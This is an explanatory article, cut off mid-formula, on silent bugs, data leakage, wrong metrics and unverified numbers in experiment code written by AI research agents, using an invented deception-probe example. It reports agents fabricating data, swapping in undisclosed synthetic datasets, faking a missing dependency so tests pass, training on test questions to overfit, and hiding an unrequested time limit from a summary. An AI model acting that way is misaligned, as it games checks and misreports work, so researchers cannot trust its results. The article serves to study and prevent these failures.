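# Silent bugs and unverified results in experiment code written by AI agents

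## How an experiment can finish without errors and still be wrong

Empirical research on AI safety consists largely of running programs. A researcher who wants to know whether a language model lies, or whether a filter stops harmful requests, needs experiment code, which collects and prepares the data, trains or queries the model, scores the output and produces the reported numbers. AI agents now write and run much of this code. An agent is a language model that writes files, runs commands and reacts to the output over many steps with little human input.

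AI agents have become good at the engineering in research, but working code doesn't guarantee a trustworthy finding. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The agents completed all of the engineering without human help. The original papers' authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both, partly because the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents' papers failed mostly because of poor research judgment, but a finding can also be wrong because the code has a bug that lets it run to the end and print a plausible but incorrect number.

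### From a question to a number

Take an invented example. A researcher suspects that a language model's internal state looks different when the model answers deceptively, and asks an agent to build a detector. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on those activations. The usual starting point is logistic regression, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) takes as its baseline for detecting deception. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a probability:

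$$p(\text{deceptive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, and training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The experiment is invented, but probes of this kind exist. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and Socha, 2025) reports probes that separated deceptive from honest arguments with a best accuracy above 90%.

The researcher has 200 scenarios, each in 5 paraphrases, and one answer from the model to each paraphrase. Of these 1,000 answers, 100 (10%) are deceptive. The agent is to hold out 200 answers for testing, which leaves 800.

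Getting from the question to a number in a paper now takes several steps. Each answer needs a label, deceptive or honest, and a saved copy of its activations. The code then splits the answers into training, validation and test sets. The probe learns from the training set, and the validation set is for choosing between versions of the probe, for instance which layer to read. The test set should stay untouched until those choices are final, because it stands in for answers nobody has seen yet. (In the example, the validation set, if the agent makes one, comes out of the 800.) Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. Scoring runs the finished probe on the 200 test answers and turns its hits and misses into a score, using a formula called the metric. Aggregation combines scores from several runs or models into an average, perhaps with a spread. Finally somebody, increasingly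 the agent, puts the average into a table and writes a sentence about what it means.

*Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* (Twist, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same path more generally, as a chain from intent through experimental design, implementation, execution and evidence to claim. Its main point is that each step has to preserve what the previous one established, so a step can be correct in itself and the whole still wrong. For example, a correct training routine will fit a probe to the wrong labels without raising an error. The program can also keep running when test data reaches the training step, when the metric measures something other than detection, when a seed meant to fix the program's random choices has no effect, or when the code replaces a failed step and continues with a different experiment.

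### Silent bugs, invented numbers and gamed scores

A silent bug is a fault that changes a program's result but lets it finish normally, without any error message. The term predates AI agents. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) examined 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. In one of them, a user trained a tiny model to 100% accuracy, saved it to disk, reloaded it and tested it again on the same four data points. Accuracy fell to 50% because Keras had changed the model's weights on reloading, and no message appeared.

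People wrote those bugs, and they were in the library rather than in anyone's experiment code, but how the user noticed the problem is still instructive. The same model should get the same score on the same data, so when the score changed after reloading, something was clearly wrong. If the script had printed only the score after reloading, the model would have looked mediocre.

A useful evaluation of agents has to score whether the program ran separately from whether its result is right. *Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) did this for an agent system that computes astrophysical curves. A run counted as executed if the output file had at least two columns of numbers and covered at least 95% of both the expected range and the expected number of points, whether or not the points were correct. A second score compared the physical settings in the agent's code with those of a reference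 solution, and a third compared the curves. Every run fell into one of four classes: it produced no valid output, it ran with the wrong settings, it ran with acceptable settings but computed the wrong thing, or it was correct. When the system had the relevant documentation, its main failure was computing the wrong thing with acceptable settings, which Rawat and Flek could detect only because they already had the correct curves.

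Crashes are a small part of what goes wrong in longer research runs. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) sorted 12,712 failures from 800 analyses of agents' runs into 45 patterns. Engineering robustness, the category that contains execution faults and numerical instability, made up 7.9% of them. The rest include problems other than silent bugs, such as invented results and criticism that the agent left unanswered.

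An invented result differs from a silent bug in that no computation produced it. If the agent writes that the probe reached 91% and no run ever printed 91%, the number is fabricated. With a silent bug, a run did produce the number but computed it wrongly. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) add a case that people often treat as fabrication, the misattributed number, which exists in the agent's files but belongs to another run, metric or experiment. They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written papers by hand. About four in five of the claims without proper support were misattributed, and the rest had no source at all. The code behind a misattributed number may be correct, because the error was made in the write-up.

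Papers define their terms differently, which matters when comparing the rates they report. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) counts as "fabricated results" any mismatch between a paper and its logs, any false reference, and any setting in the text that differs from the configuration file, even a mistyped learning rate. Silent failures and fabrication also overlap in practice, because a silent failure can lead an agent to invent a number. *PRBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce physics papers, describes scripts that ran to completion and produced zero output. The agents typically accepted such output as valid, and in the worst cases made up data instead.

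In deliberate gaming, which the literature calls reward hacking, the agent finds a way to pass the check without doing the task. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to get existing software running. A component was missing, and the tests passed only because the agent had created a replacement for it. This kind of fault arises because of the check, whereas a silent bug would be in the code even if nothing were checked. The finished file may not show which of the two it contains, and sometimes the only way to tell is to read the trace, the full record of the agent's commands, outputs and messages. Gaming was apparently not the main problem in the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied. The criteria meant to catch overt cheating, such as hard-coded values, almost never flagged anything in 540 judgments, although a single language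 model made those judgments and may have missed some cases.

Any of these faults can go unnoticed in an unverified result, which is a reported number that nobody has both traced to a run and confirmed to measure what it is supposed to measure. Both checks are needed because a number can match its log file exactly and still come from a faulty experiment. An unverified number may still be true. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a cautious program that traces numbers to their sources. When people checked the claims it could not confirm, they found a source for 57% of them in one sample and 72% in another.

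Outsiders often cannot even trace how a result was produced. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems. Code was public for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### Why a clean run proves so little

Research code usually can't be checked against a known answer the way ordinary software can. A programmer who writes a payroll system knows that 40 hours at $20 an hour comes to $800, and can write a test that fails if the program prints anything else. Software engineers call the source of that known answer an oracle. Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies and found the lack of an oracle to be a central difficulty. Scientists often write a program to learn an answer nobody has. Sometimes no single correct answer exists, and when an approximate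 one does, it is hard to say how large a difference from it indicates a fault.

You can tell that a crashed program has failed without knowing what it was meant to do. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that silent bugs have no such universal criterion, because the right output depends on the function, the input and the context of the call.

Boxo and colleagues found that probe accuracy was at chance level in small models, 70–80% in models above 7 billion parameters, and over 90% in versions trained to reason at length. In the early layers, accuracy stayed near 50%. Almost any accuracy from 50% to near 100% therefore has a precedent, so if faulty code printed 88%, the result would not look suspicious to readers.

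The agent can write tests, and they can all pass without showing that the experiment measures the detection of deception. One test might confirm that the table of activations has 1,000 rows, and another that the scoring function returns 100% when every prediction matches its label. These tests are useful, but they only show that parts of the program do what the agent intended. If the agent misunderstood the request, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

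Even when the correct result is known, comparing an agent's final number with it can fail to reveal that the agent ran a different experiment. Twist and colleagues cite a case in which an agent, asked to reproduce a published experiment, reached the target accuracy of about 0.89 using a different subset of the evaluation data and a different procedure.

Scientists' testing habits make the problem worse. Only 12 of the 62 studies in Kanewala and Bieman's review reported using any standard level or type of software testing, such as tests of single functions, and 8 of those 12 used just one. Scientists tended to test code to assess their theory rather than to find faults in the code. Some concluded that they needed to change the physics in their model, and later discovered that the cause was a small programming error. The review's counts are dated, since it covers literature only up to January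 2013, but expert review is still scarce. Samsonau (2026), in *scicode-lint*, cites an estimate of 10,000 research software engineers worldwide for a research community of millions, and notes that scientists who write their own code rarely get an expert review of it. Linters, which scan source code for known kinds of mistake, do not make up for the lack of review, because code with a methodological error can look correct.

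When such errors are caught, it is usually by a person with a reason to be suspicious. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes agent-written code that was valid and plausible in its context but semantically wrong. Adversarial human review and extensive testing exposed the error after automated checks alone had missed it.

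### Which results get a second look

Researchers with high hopes for a model assume they made a mistake when it performs poorly, and they go back to adjust it. When it performs well, they tend to believe the result, though that is when they should look hardest for flaws. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, describe this pattern in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*. Peer review does little to correct it, because reading code is not part of a reviewer's job.

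Suppose 100 experiments contain 20 silent bugs, of which 10 raise the score and 10 lower it by a similar amount. The researchers investigate disappointing results and fix 8 of the 10 bugs that lower the score. They rarely question good results, so they fix only 2 of the 10 bugs that raise it. Of the 10 bugs left, 8 raise the score. The original 20 roughly cancelled out on average, but checking mainly the disappointing results has biased the average score upward.

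Physicists worried about this long before machine learning. In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman describe stopping bias, in which an investigator keeps finding and correcting mistakes until the result agrees with expectation, and then stops. They think it is probably the most common bias in their field. Four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s agree closely with one another but differ by about 17 km/s from the value that later experiments established. Klein and Roodman also compared published measurements of four particle properties with the averages known at the time and with the eventual values. The measurements were closer to the old averages (a χ² of 131 against 250, for about the same number of data points, where lower means a better fit). They don't call this proof, because experiments that shared flawed techniques could produce the same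 clustering. Their version of the problem is slightly broader than Kapoor and Narayanan's, since it favors whatever result the investigator expects. For example, a researcher convinced that probes do not work could accept a probe's failure without finding the bug that caused it.

In *Coding Agents doing Science... not well*, a post on his blog Marginally Interesting, Mikio Braun argues that a coding agent can add to a researcher's wishful thinking rather than remove it. He thinks developers have trained and prompted coding agents to think like software engineers and treat the absence of error messages as success. His agent called a 5% error rate amazing and proposed committing the code. It was excited about a 1% error on a class that turned out to have 5 data points. It also added a time limit he had not asked for, which cut off 9 of 20 simulation cases, and left that out of its summary.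 Braun bases his argument on his recent data-science work with a coding agent, without any measurements, and the cause he proposes is a guess.

Larger studies partly support this account. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* found that failures were concentrated in the stage where agents check their own work. But two of the five most common patterns were letting critical flaws through and leaving adverse evidence unaddressed, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that simply sees no errors and declares success. Kirgis and colleagues saw something similar. Their agents sent drafts out for AI review over dozens of rounds, never got an acceptance from their own reviewing, and received many of the objections that the human authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to the findings they already had.

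## Test data that reaches the training process

Data leakage happens when information from the test data, or information that would be unavailable in real use, reaches the model or the choices made about it before the final test. Leakage usually raises the score, which makes the bug easy to miss because researchers rarely question good results.

Kapoor and Narayanan keep a running survey of leakage at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. Its latest count, from May 2024, is 648 affected papers in 30 fields, all with errors made by humans. One review in the survey found problems in 156 of 171 law papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also examined the code behind four political-science papers that claimed complex models predict civil wars better than logistic regression does. They found leakage that nobody could have detected from the papers alone, and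 once they corrected it, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

Their taxonomy has eight types of leakage in three groups:

- The training and test data are not properly separated. There may be no test set at all, preprocessing or feature selection may use both sets together, or the same items may appear in both.
- The model uses features it should not have, such as a stand-in for the answer.
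- The test set does not represent the cases that the claim is about. Its items may be older than the training data or related to it, or the sample may be skewed.

### What the leaks look like in code

Suppose the agent building the deception probe rescales the activations so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The order of two steps decides whether the test data leaks:

```python
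# Leaky: means and spreads come from all 1,000 answers
H = StandardScaler().fit_transform(H)
H_train, H_test = split(H)

# Correct: they come from the 800 training answers only
H_train, H_test = split(H)
scaler = StandardScaler().fit(H_train)
H_train, H_test = scaler.transform(H_train), scaler.transform(H_test)
```

This leak is usually harmless, because an average over 1,000 answers is close to an average over 800 and uses no labels. Preprocessing that uses the labels is more dangerous. Suppose the agent uses all 1,000 labels to pick the 25 activations that best separate deceptive from honest answers, and keeps only those. Among thousands of activations, some will match the test labels by chance, and the selection favors them, which inflates the probe's test score.

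A feature can also give the answer away by itself:

```python
X = table.drop(columns=["deceptive"])   # "judge_score" is still in X
```

If a judge model scored every answer and the agent labeled those with high scores as deceptive, dropping the label column still leaves the score column, which is a near copy of it. Finding such columns requires knowing where each one came from and whether it would exist when somebody uses the detector.

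Leaks from the future often come from a wrong date condition. DataRobot's *Running Code and Failing Models* (2021), a software vendor's account of errors that one of its data scientists found, describes one in a well-known deep-learning textbook. The code was meant to train on auction sales before November 2011 and test on later ones, but some later sales ended up in the training data. An invented line shows how easily this happens:

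```python
# Leaky: also keeps January to October of 2012 and later years
train = sales[(sales.year < 2011) | (sales.month < 11)]

# Correct
train = sales[sales.date < "2011-11-01"]
```

Finally, the test data can leak through a decision without ever entering the training set:

```python
# Leaky: the test set picks the layer
best = max(layers, key=lambda k: score(probe[k], test[k]))

# Correct: the validation set picks it, and the test set is used once
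best = max(layers, key=lambda k: score(probe[k], validation[k]))
print(score(probe[best], test[best]))
```

If all layers are equally informative, the leaky version picks the layer that happened to score highest on these 200 test answers, so chance inflates the reported score.

### Paraphrases on both sides of the split

Duplicates are the simplest case of training and test items that are not independent. SARCOS, a dataset of robot arm movements, has a separate test file with 4,449 rows. After more than a hundred papers had used the dataset, DataRobot found that 4,445 of those rows were also in the training file. A model can get nearly perfect results on such a test by memorizing the training data.

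The probe example has no exact duplicates, but it does have 5 paraphrases of each of its 200 scenarios. The obvious way to hold out 200 answers is to draw them at random:

```python
train, test = train_test_split(answers, test_size=200)
```

Take any answer in the test set. Each of the other four answers to the same scenario has about a 20% chance of being in the test set too. The chance that all four are there, leaving none in training, is

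$$0.2^4 = 0.0016$$

About 99.8% of the test answers have at least one paraphrase of the same scenario in the training data, and on average they have 3.2 of the four paraphrases there.

This matters if the model tends to lie in some scenarios and not in others. In the extreme case, it lies in all five paraphrases of 20 scenarios and never in the other 180, which gives the 100 deceptive answers. A probe could then catch nearly all the deceptive test answers without learning anything about deception, by recognizing each scenario and repeating the label it had in training. On new scenarios, it would do no better than guessing. Real models are presumably less consistent across paraphrases, so this would inflate the test results less.

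Even a model as simple as logistic regression can memorize its training data. A layer often has several thousand activations, and the probe has a weight for each one but only 800 training answers. With more weights than examples, it can usually fit any pattern of labels perfectly.

The correction is to split by scenario, so that all five paraphrases go to the same side:

```python
splitter = GroupShuffleSplit(n_splits=1, test_size=0.2, random_state=0)
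train, test = next(splitter.split(H, y, groups=scenario_id))
assert not set(scenario_id[train]) & set(scenario_id[test])
```

The last line stops the program if any scenario appears on both sides of the split. The validation set also has to be split off by scenario, or the choice of layer will favor memorization. The 200 test answers come from only 40 scenarios, so the score will vary more from one split to the next than the number of answers suggests.

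With the random split, nothing in the output looks wrong. Memorization usually produces a high training score and a low test score, but here both are high. If the validation set also comes from a random split, its score is high too. The researcher would discover the problem only when the probe failed on new scenarios.

### How much each mistake adds

Two studies measured the size of these effects by running the same analysis with and without a single mistake. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) used 8 datasets and 3 kinds of model, and *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used 2,047 datasets. Both measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect model has an AUC of 100%. The table shows how many percentage points each mistake added to AUC on average.

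| Mistake | Sharma | Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling fitted on all the data | −0.01 | 0.0 |
| Features selected using test labels | 1.93 | 1.8 with many features for the number of rows, otherwise negligible |
| Categories replaced by their average label, test labels included | 2.42 | 2.1 |
| Copies of test rows in training | 1.52 | 0.4 to 2.4, depending on the model |
| Best of 10 configurations picked on the test set | not measured | 4.0 |
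| Training stopped according to the test score | not measured | 0.8 |
| Random split of data that changes over time | not measured | 2.3 |

The range for copied rows comes from a companion paper, Roth's *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026).

Both studies found that scaling before the split, the standard textbook example of leakage, hardly matters on data like theirs, while leaks that involve the labels do. In the third row, the size of the leak depends on how many items share a category. If a category has $c$ members, a test item's own label makes up about $1/c$ of the feature used to predict it. Sharma found an inflation of 5.87 points with two items per category and 0.61 with fifty. An agent that gave the probe each scenario's average deception rate, calculated from all the answers, would create this kind of leak with $c = 5$.

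The 4.0-point gain from picking the best configuration overstates the effect of the leak. Roth compared the best of ten configurations with one chosen at random, and the best of ten often scores higher partly because it is a better model and partly by luck. Choosing the configuration on a validation set would keep the gain that comes from a better model.

The figures for copied rows are probably too low for a probe, because a probe on thousands of activations can memorize much more than a model trained on Sharma's datasets, which had at most 150 features. Sharma found that copies added only 0.65 points for logistic regression, against 2.55 for random forests, which memorize more easily. Both studies used tables of ordinary measurements, and Roth leaves open whether the results apply to text or grouped data.

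Some cases are also worse than the averages suggest. Sharma found no inflation from filling in missing values with column medians, but one of the civil-war papers went wrong because missing values in the training and test data were filled in together. More elaborate methods can carry much more information between the training and test data than a median.

### A test with a known ceiling

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a research task from hypothesis to finished paper. It checks them for data leakage, favorable choice of datasets, misuse of metrics, and selective reporting of good results.

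The task was invented so that the language models could not have seen it in training. Each item is a sequence of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colors. A hidden rule determines whether a sequence is accepted. For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The system has to build a program that learns from labeled examples how to classify sequences.

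For the leakage experiment, Luo and colleagues supplied 20,000 training items, 5,000 validation items and 10,000 test items. They then flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, either in all three sets or only in the validation and test sets, and did not tell the systems. A program that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would still disagree with every flipped label, so its test accuracy could not exceed 80% or 70%. The systems received those figures as the best published results, which they were supposed to beat. Each system did 20 runs, five per setting. The results were:

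| Flipped labels | Ceiling | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in all sets | 80% | 49.8–77.7% | 78.6–80.3% |
| 20% in validation and test | 80% | 50.2–79.8% | 77.3–100% |
| 30% in all sets | 70% | 50.4–69.0% | 69.6–100% |
| 30% in validation and test | 70% | 53.2–71.0% | 67.5–69.9% |

Six runs exceeded the ceiling, one by Agent Laboratory and five by The AI Scientist v2, but none of them had peeked at the test data. Agent Laboratory had evaluated only a subset of the data, while The AI Scientist v2 had either used a subset or made up a dataset. Three of the five runs by The AI Scientist v2 reached 100%, presumably because the made-up data had no flipped labels.

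Luo and colleagues found a seventh substitution in an Agent Laboratory run that scored 66%, below its ceiling of 70%. The system had created a synthetic dataset and logged faster training or prototyping as the reason. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change, and papers from The AI Scientist v2 sometimes omitted such changes too. Readers would have assumed the scores came from the full benchmark.

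Because the flips are random, no program can work out which labels were flipped without seeing them. A score well above the ceiling therefore means that the flipped labels leaked or that the program used different data, and you can notice it without reading any code. But on a random subset of 1,000 items with a ceiling of 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so Agent Laboratory's 71% could easily be luck.

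A score below the ceiling is much less informative. Eight of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 57%, barely better than guessing, and a leak that lifted one of them from 52% to 62% would have gone unnoticed. Comparing scores with the ceiling also misses leaks that don't reveal the flipped labels, such as scaling on all the data or including a feature that encodes the original, correct label. Such a feature can raise the score to 80% but no further.

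This test would also miss the leak from splitting by answer in the probe example. If the researcher flipped 20% of the answer labels independently, the paraphrases in training would still help the probe guess whether a scenario was deceptive, but not whether a particular test label had been flipped. Flipping the labels of whole scenarios would work better, because all five paraphrases of a flipped scenario would carry the same wrong label, and a probe that had memorized scenarios could score far above 80%.

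The finding that neither system peeked covers only the leaks this test can detect. Even for those, zero cases in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that test information can leak at other stages of model building. In a separate experiment, they found that both systems' internal scoring favored runs with good test results.

### What newer agents do

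These results come from 2025, when The AI Scientist v2 used OpenAI's o3-mini as its code model. More recent studies have found leakage in agents' work, though each looked at a different kind.

*SemPipes* (2026) reports that agents often join the training and test data and preprocess them together. Its evidence is three code examples each from AIDE and CatDB, two systems that generate machine-learning programs, found in what it describes as a superficial search. The paper suggests that language models may copy the habit from Kaggle, a site for prediction contests, where the aim is to do well on one fixed test set. Roth similarly argues that language models learn to use the test set for model selection because most example code does. Neither source has measurements of how often these mistakes happen. When the joint preprocessing is only scaling, the effect on the score is probably small.

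Training directly on test questions is more serious. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave agents ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model's score on a given benchmark, and prohibited them from using test data. A judge model flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents, including 12 in Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs.

Some of these cases were clearly deliberate. In one script, the agent repeated the test questions ten times and wrote in a comment that this was to overfit. Others look like honest mistakes. The public copy of BFCL, a test of whether models can call software functions correctly, has a section named "train" that contains the evaluation questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice. Claude Opus 4.6 also used a public training set that contained problems derived from another benchmark. Rank and colleagues count all of this as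 reward hacking, so we can't tell from their numbers how much was unintentional. The judge model may also have made mistakes.

The most recent measurement concerns leaking features, which would not be available at the time of prediction. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to choose the inputs for a model that predicts deaths in hospital. The available columns included the length of the stay and the procedures performed, which nobody knows when a patient is admitted. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash each chose leaking columns in all 10 runs when the instructions did not limit them to information available at admission. With an explicit limit, neither chose leaking columns in 10 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 did not choose any in either condition, but that result comes from a chat run rather than repeated runs.

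One sentence in the instructions seems to have prevented leaks, though ten clean runs are weak evidence of safety, because an agent that leaked 20% of the time would still produce ten clean runs about one time in ten. Older models leaked despite the limit. In August, Bao and colleagues recorded leaks in 9 of 10 runs by DeepSeek-chat and 4 of 10 by GPT-4o, although they no longer have the raw logs. They don't attribute any intent to the agents. A simple selection procedure with no language model, which repeatedly added whichever column most improved the validation score, also picked the leaking columns.

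## Scores that measure the wrong thing

Even when training and test data are cleanly separated, the code can go wrong at any step in turning a model's outputs into a score. Leakage usually raises scores, but scoring errors can raise or lower them, and can change which model looks better if they affect one model more than another.

### A detector that never detects anything

Suppose the 200 test answers in the probe example include 20 deceptive ones, and the probe classifies every answer as honest. Accuracy, the share of predictions that match the labels, is 180/200, or 90%.

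Other common measures depend on the positive class, which is the class the code is supposed to detect. If that is deception, a true positive (TP) is a deceptive answer that the probe flags, a false positive (FP) is an honest answer that it flags, and a false negative (FN) is a deceptive answer that it misses. Then:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

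Recall is the share of deceptive answers that the probe flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are deceptive. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. The probe that labels every answer honest has no true positives, so its recall and F1 are both 0.

If the code treats honesty as the positive class instead, the same predictions give 180 true positives, 20 false positives and no false negatives, and F1 rises to 360/380, or 0.95. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, this can happen by default:

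```python
y = LabelEncoder().fit_transform(labels)  # alphabetical: deceptive = 0, honest = 1
f1_score(y, predictions)                  # positive class is 1, so this scores honesty
f1_score(y, predictions, pos_label=0)     # this scores deception
```

The code can also average over both classes, in one of two ways. Micro-averaging adds up both classes' counts before applying the formula. Each of the 20 errors is then a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, so F1 is 360/400, or 0.90. When every answer has exactly one label, micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy. Macro-averaging calculates F1 for each class and takes the plain average, here (0 + 0.95)/2, or about 0.47.

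The table compares the always-honest probe with a useful one that catches 12 of the 20 deceptive answers and raises 10 false alarms.

| Measure | Always "honest" | Useful probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 91% |
| F1, honesty as positive class | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| F1, micro-averaged | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| F1, macro-averaged | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| F1, deception as positive class | 0 | 0.57 |
| Recall on deception | 0% | 60% |

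A paper that reports only "F1 = 0.95" could be describing either probe. Their accuracies differ by one point, which readers would probably attribute to chance. Macro-averaged F1 separates the two, but the probe that has never detected anything scores 0.47, which looks like the score of a weak detector.

Some mistakes with the positive class are easier to spot. If the code gives the AUC function the probability of honesty instead of the probability of deception, an AUC of 85% comes out as 15%. A reader who saw a score that far below chance would know something was backwards.

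### Correct answers that the parser rejects

Many evaluations score text, so a parser first has to find the model's answer in a paragraph of prose. The parser can reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it.

This happened on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models run by the company Hugging Face. One of its tests, MATH-Hard, has 1,324 difficult math problems. Models had to end each response with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A parser looked for that sentence, converted the answer into a mathematical expression and compared it with the solution.

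Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at each step of checking math answers. The parser found no answer in "So it's \frac{1}{9}" because the fixed sentence it expected was missing. It couldn't parse intervals, matrices or "100%", and it reduced the equation of a plane to 0. It also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers.

The leaderboard showed ordinary percentages, so a reader could notice a wrong score only by knowing what to expect. ChuckMcSneed's forum post *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* pointed out that this model scored very low in math compared with the base model and the rest of its family. SandInTheDunes's *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* reported the same gap and quoted a Reddit user who had read the raw answers and found correct ones counted as invalid. The leaderboard's staff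 replied to ChuckMcSneed that the model had not followed the required format, which the prompt demonstrated with examples. That defense would be fair if the test were also meant to measure format-following, but people were reading the score as a measure of mathematical ability.

In February 2025, Hugging Face announced that it had replaced the parser and re-scored all 3,751 models. On average, the models solved 61 more MATH-Hard problems, a gain of 4.66 points, but the gains varied enough to change the rankings. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores because they usually put answers in a LaTeX box that the old parser could not read. Qwen's more than doubled theirs. The top 20 on MATH-Hard changed almost completely. On the overall leaderboard, the top four stayed in place, while some models climbed 200 places or more.

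The new parser may also have faults. Hugging Face's list of repaired examples gives the parser's output for a boxed 41 as 4, although that could be a typo.

A parser can also accept too much. Suppose a judge model labels the 1,000 answers in the probe example, and the agent extracts its verdicts like this:

```python
deceptive = "deceptive" in verdict.lower()
```

The line also matches "This answer is not deceptive." If the judge phrases one in ten of its 900 honest verdicts that way, 90 of the 190 answers labeled deceptive will be honest. The probe will train on those labels, and the test set will contain the same mistake.

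### Items missing from the total

Some items never get an answer, because the model refuses, the request times out or the reply reaches its length limit. A common way to handle them is to drop them:

```python
results = [r for r in results if r.answer is not None]
accuracy = sum(r.correct for r in results) / len(results)
```

Suppose the researcher wants to compare the probe with a language model that judges whether each of the 200 test answers is deceptive. The judge returns no verdict on 40 of them and is right about 144 of the other 160. The code scores only those 160 and prints 90%, but the judge was right about only 72% of the full 200. In the results table, its 90% appears next to a probe score based on all 200 answers, and readers can't see the difference unless the table gives the number of items in each row. Missing items are also rarely a random sample. Long answers, for example,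 are more likely to time out and may also be harder to judge.

Counting every missing item as an error isn't always right, because it treats a model that declines to guess the same as one that guesses wrong, and this can matter a great deal. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied training in which a program checks a model's answers and rewards the correct ones. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no extractable answer to 2,492, while a model of the same family and size that had been through such training left only 63 unanswered. On the questions both models attempted, their accuracy was almost identical, at 17.4% and 17.1% respectively.

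A table covering only the questions both models answered would therefore show no benefit from the training. A table that counted unanswered questions as wrong would make the trained model look better, because it would get credit for every correct answer, including lucky guesses, to questions the other model skipped. Neither table would show how many of those skipped questions the trained model got wrong.

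### Baselines that never had a fair chance

Most papers base their claim on the gap between a new method's score and a baseline's. An error that lowers the baseline's score widens that gap just as much as one that raises the new method's score.

One way to lower a baseline is to give it fewer attempts. Under a metric called pass@k, a problem counts as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is

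$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, a model with a 30% chance of solving each problem per attempt scores 30% with one attempt and 94% with eight. Tu and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in papers where the newly trained model gets many attempts and the original model gets only one or five. The results table then shows a large improvement even if the training did nothing.

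Tu and colleagues also reran several well-known models with matched settings. On AIME-24, a set of 30 competition problems, two models' scores differed from the published ones by 7.87 and 6.14 points. Some of the original papers had used different metrics or numbers of attempts, so they treat these differences as evidence of how much scores depend on the evaluation method.

An unsuitable prompt can lower a baseline too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that claimed to improve language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning. In most of them, the model's score before this training was well below the one published by its developer or a standardized evaluation. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original model did when properly evaluated. One of the seven papers reported that random rewards raised a Qwen model's math score by 21.4 points,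 compared with 28.8 for rewards based on the correct answers. If the original model was losing points because of the prompt or the answer format, much of that gain could come from learning the format.

Chandak and colleagues compared published scores without rerunning the models. They acknowledge that some comparisons aren't entirely fair, because the developer's scores came from prompts with worked examples. Their analysis casts doubt on the reported gains but can't show how much of each gain is real.

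Weak baselines are also common in research that doesn't involve language models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solves partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of the papers underreported how well the standard methods perform.

An agent that writes the code for both rows of the table can easily do the same. It might tune the probe over 30 layers but write only one prompt for the competing judge model. Both scores would be correct, but part of the gap between them would come from the extra work on the probe.

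### Choosing the metric and the benchmark

The agent may also compute a metric correctly but choose the wrong one, or choose the one that makes its result look best. Luo and colleagues tested for this with their invented symbol-sequence task and the same two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They needed two metrics that were equally valid but could disagree. The first is shape-weighted accuracy:

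$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i C_s(S_i)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]}{\sum_i C_s(S_i)}$$

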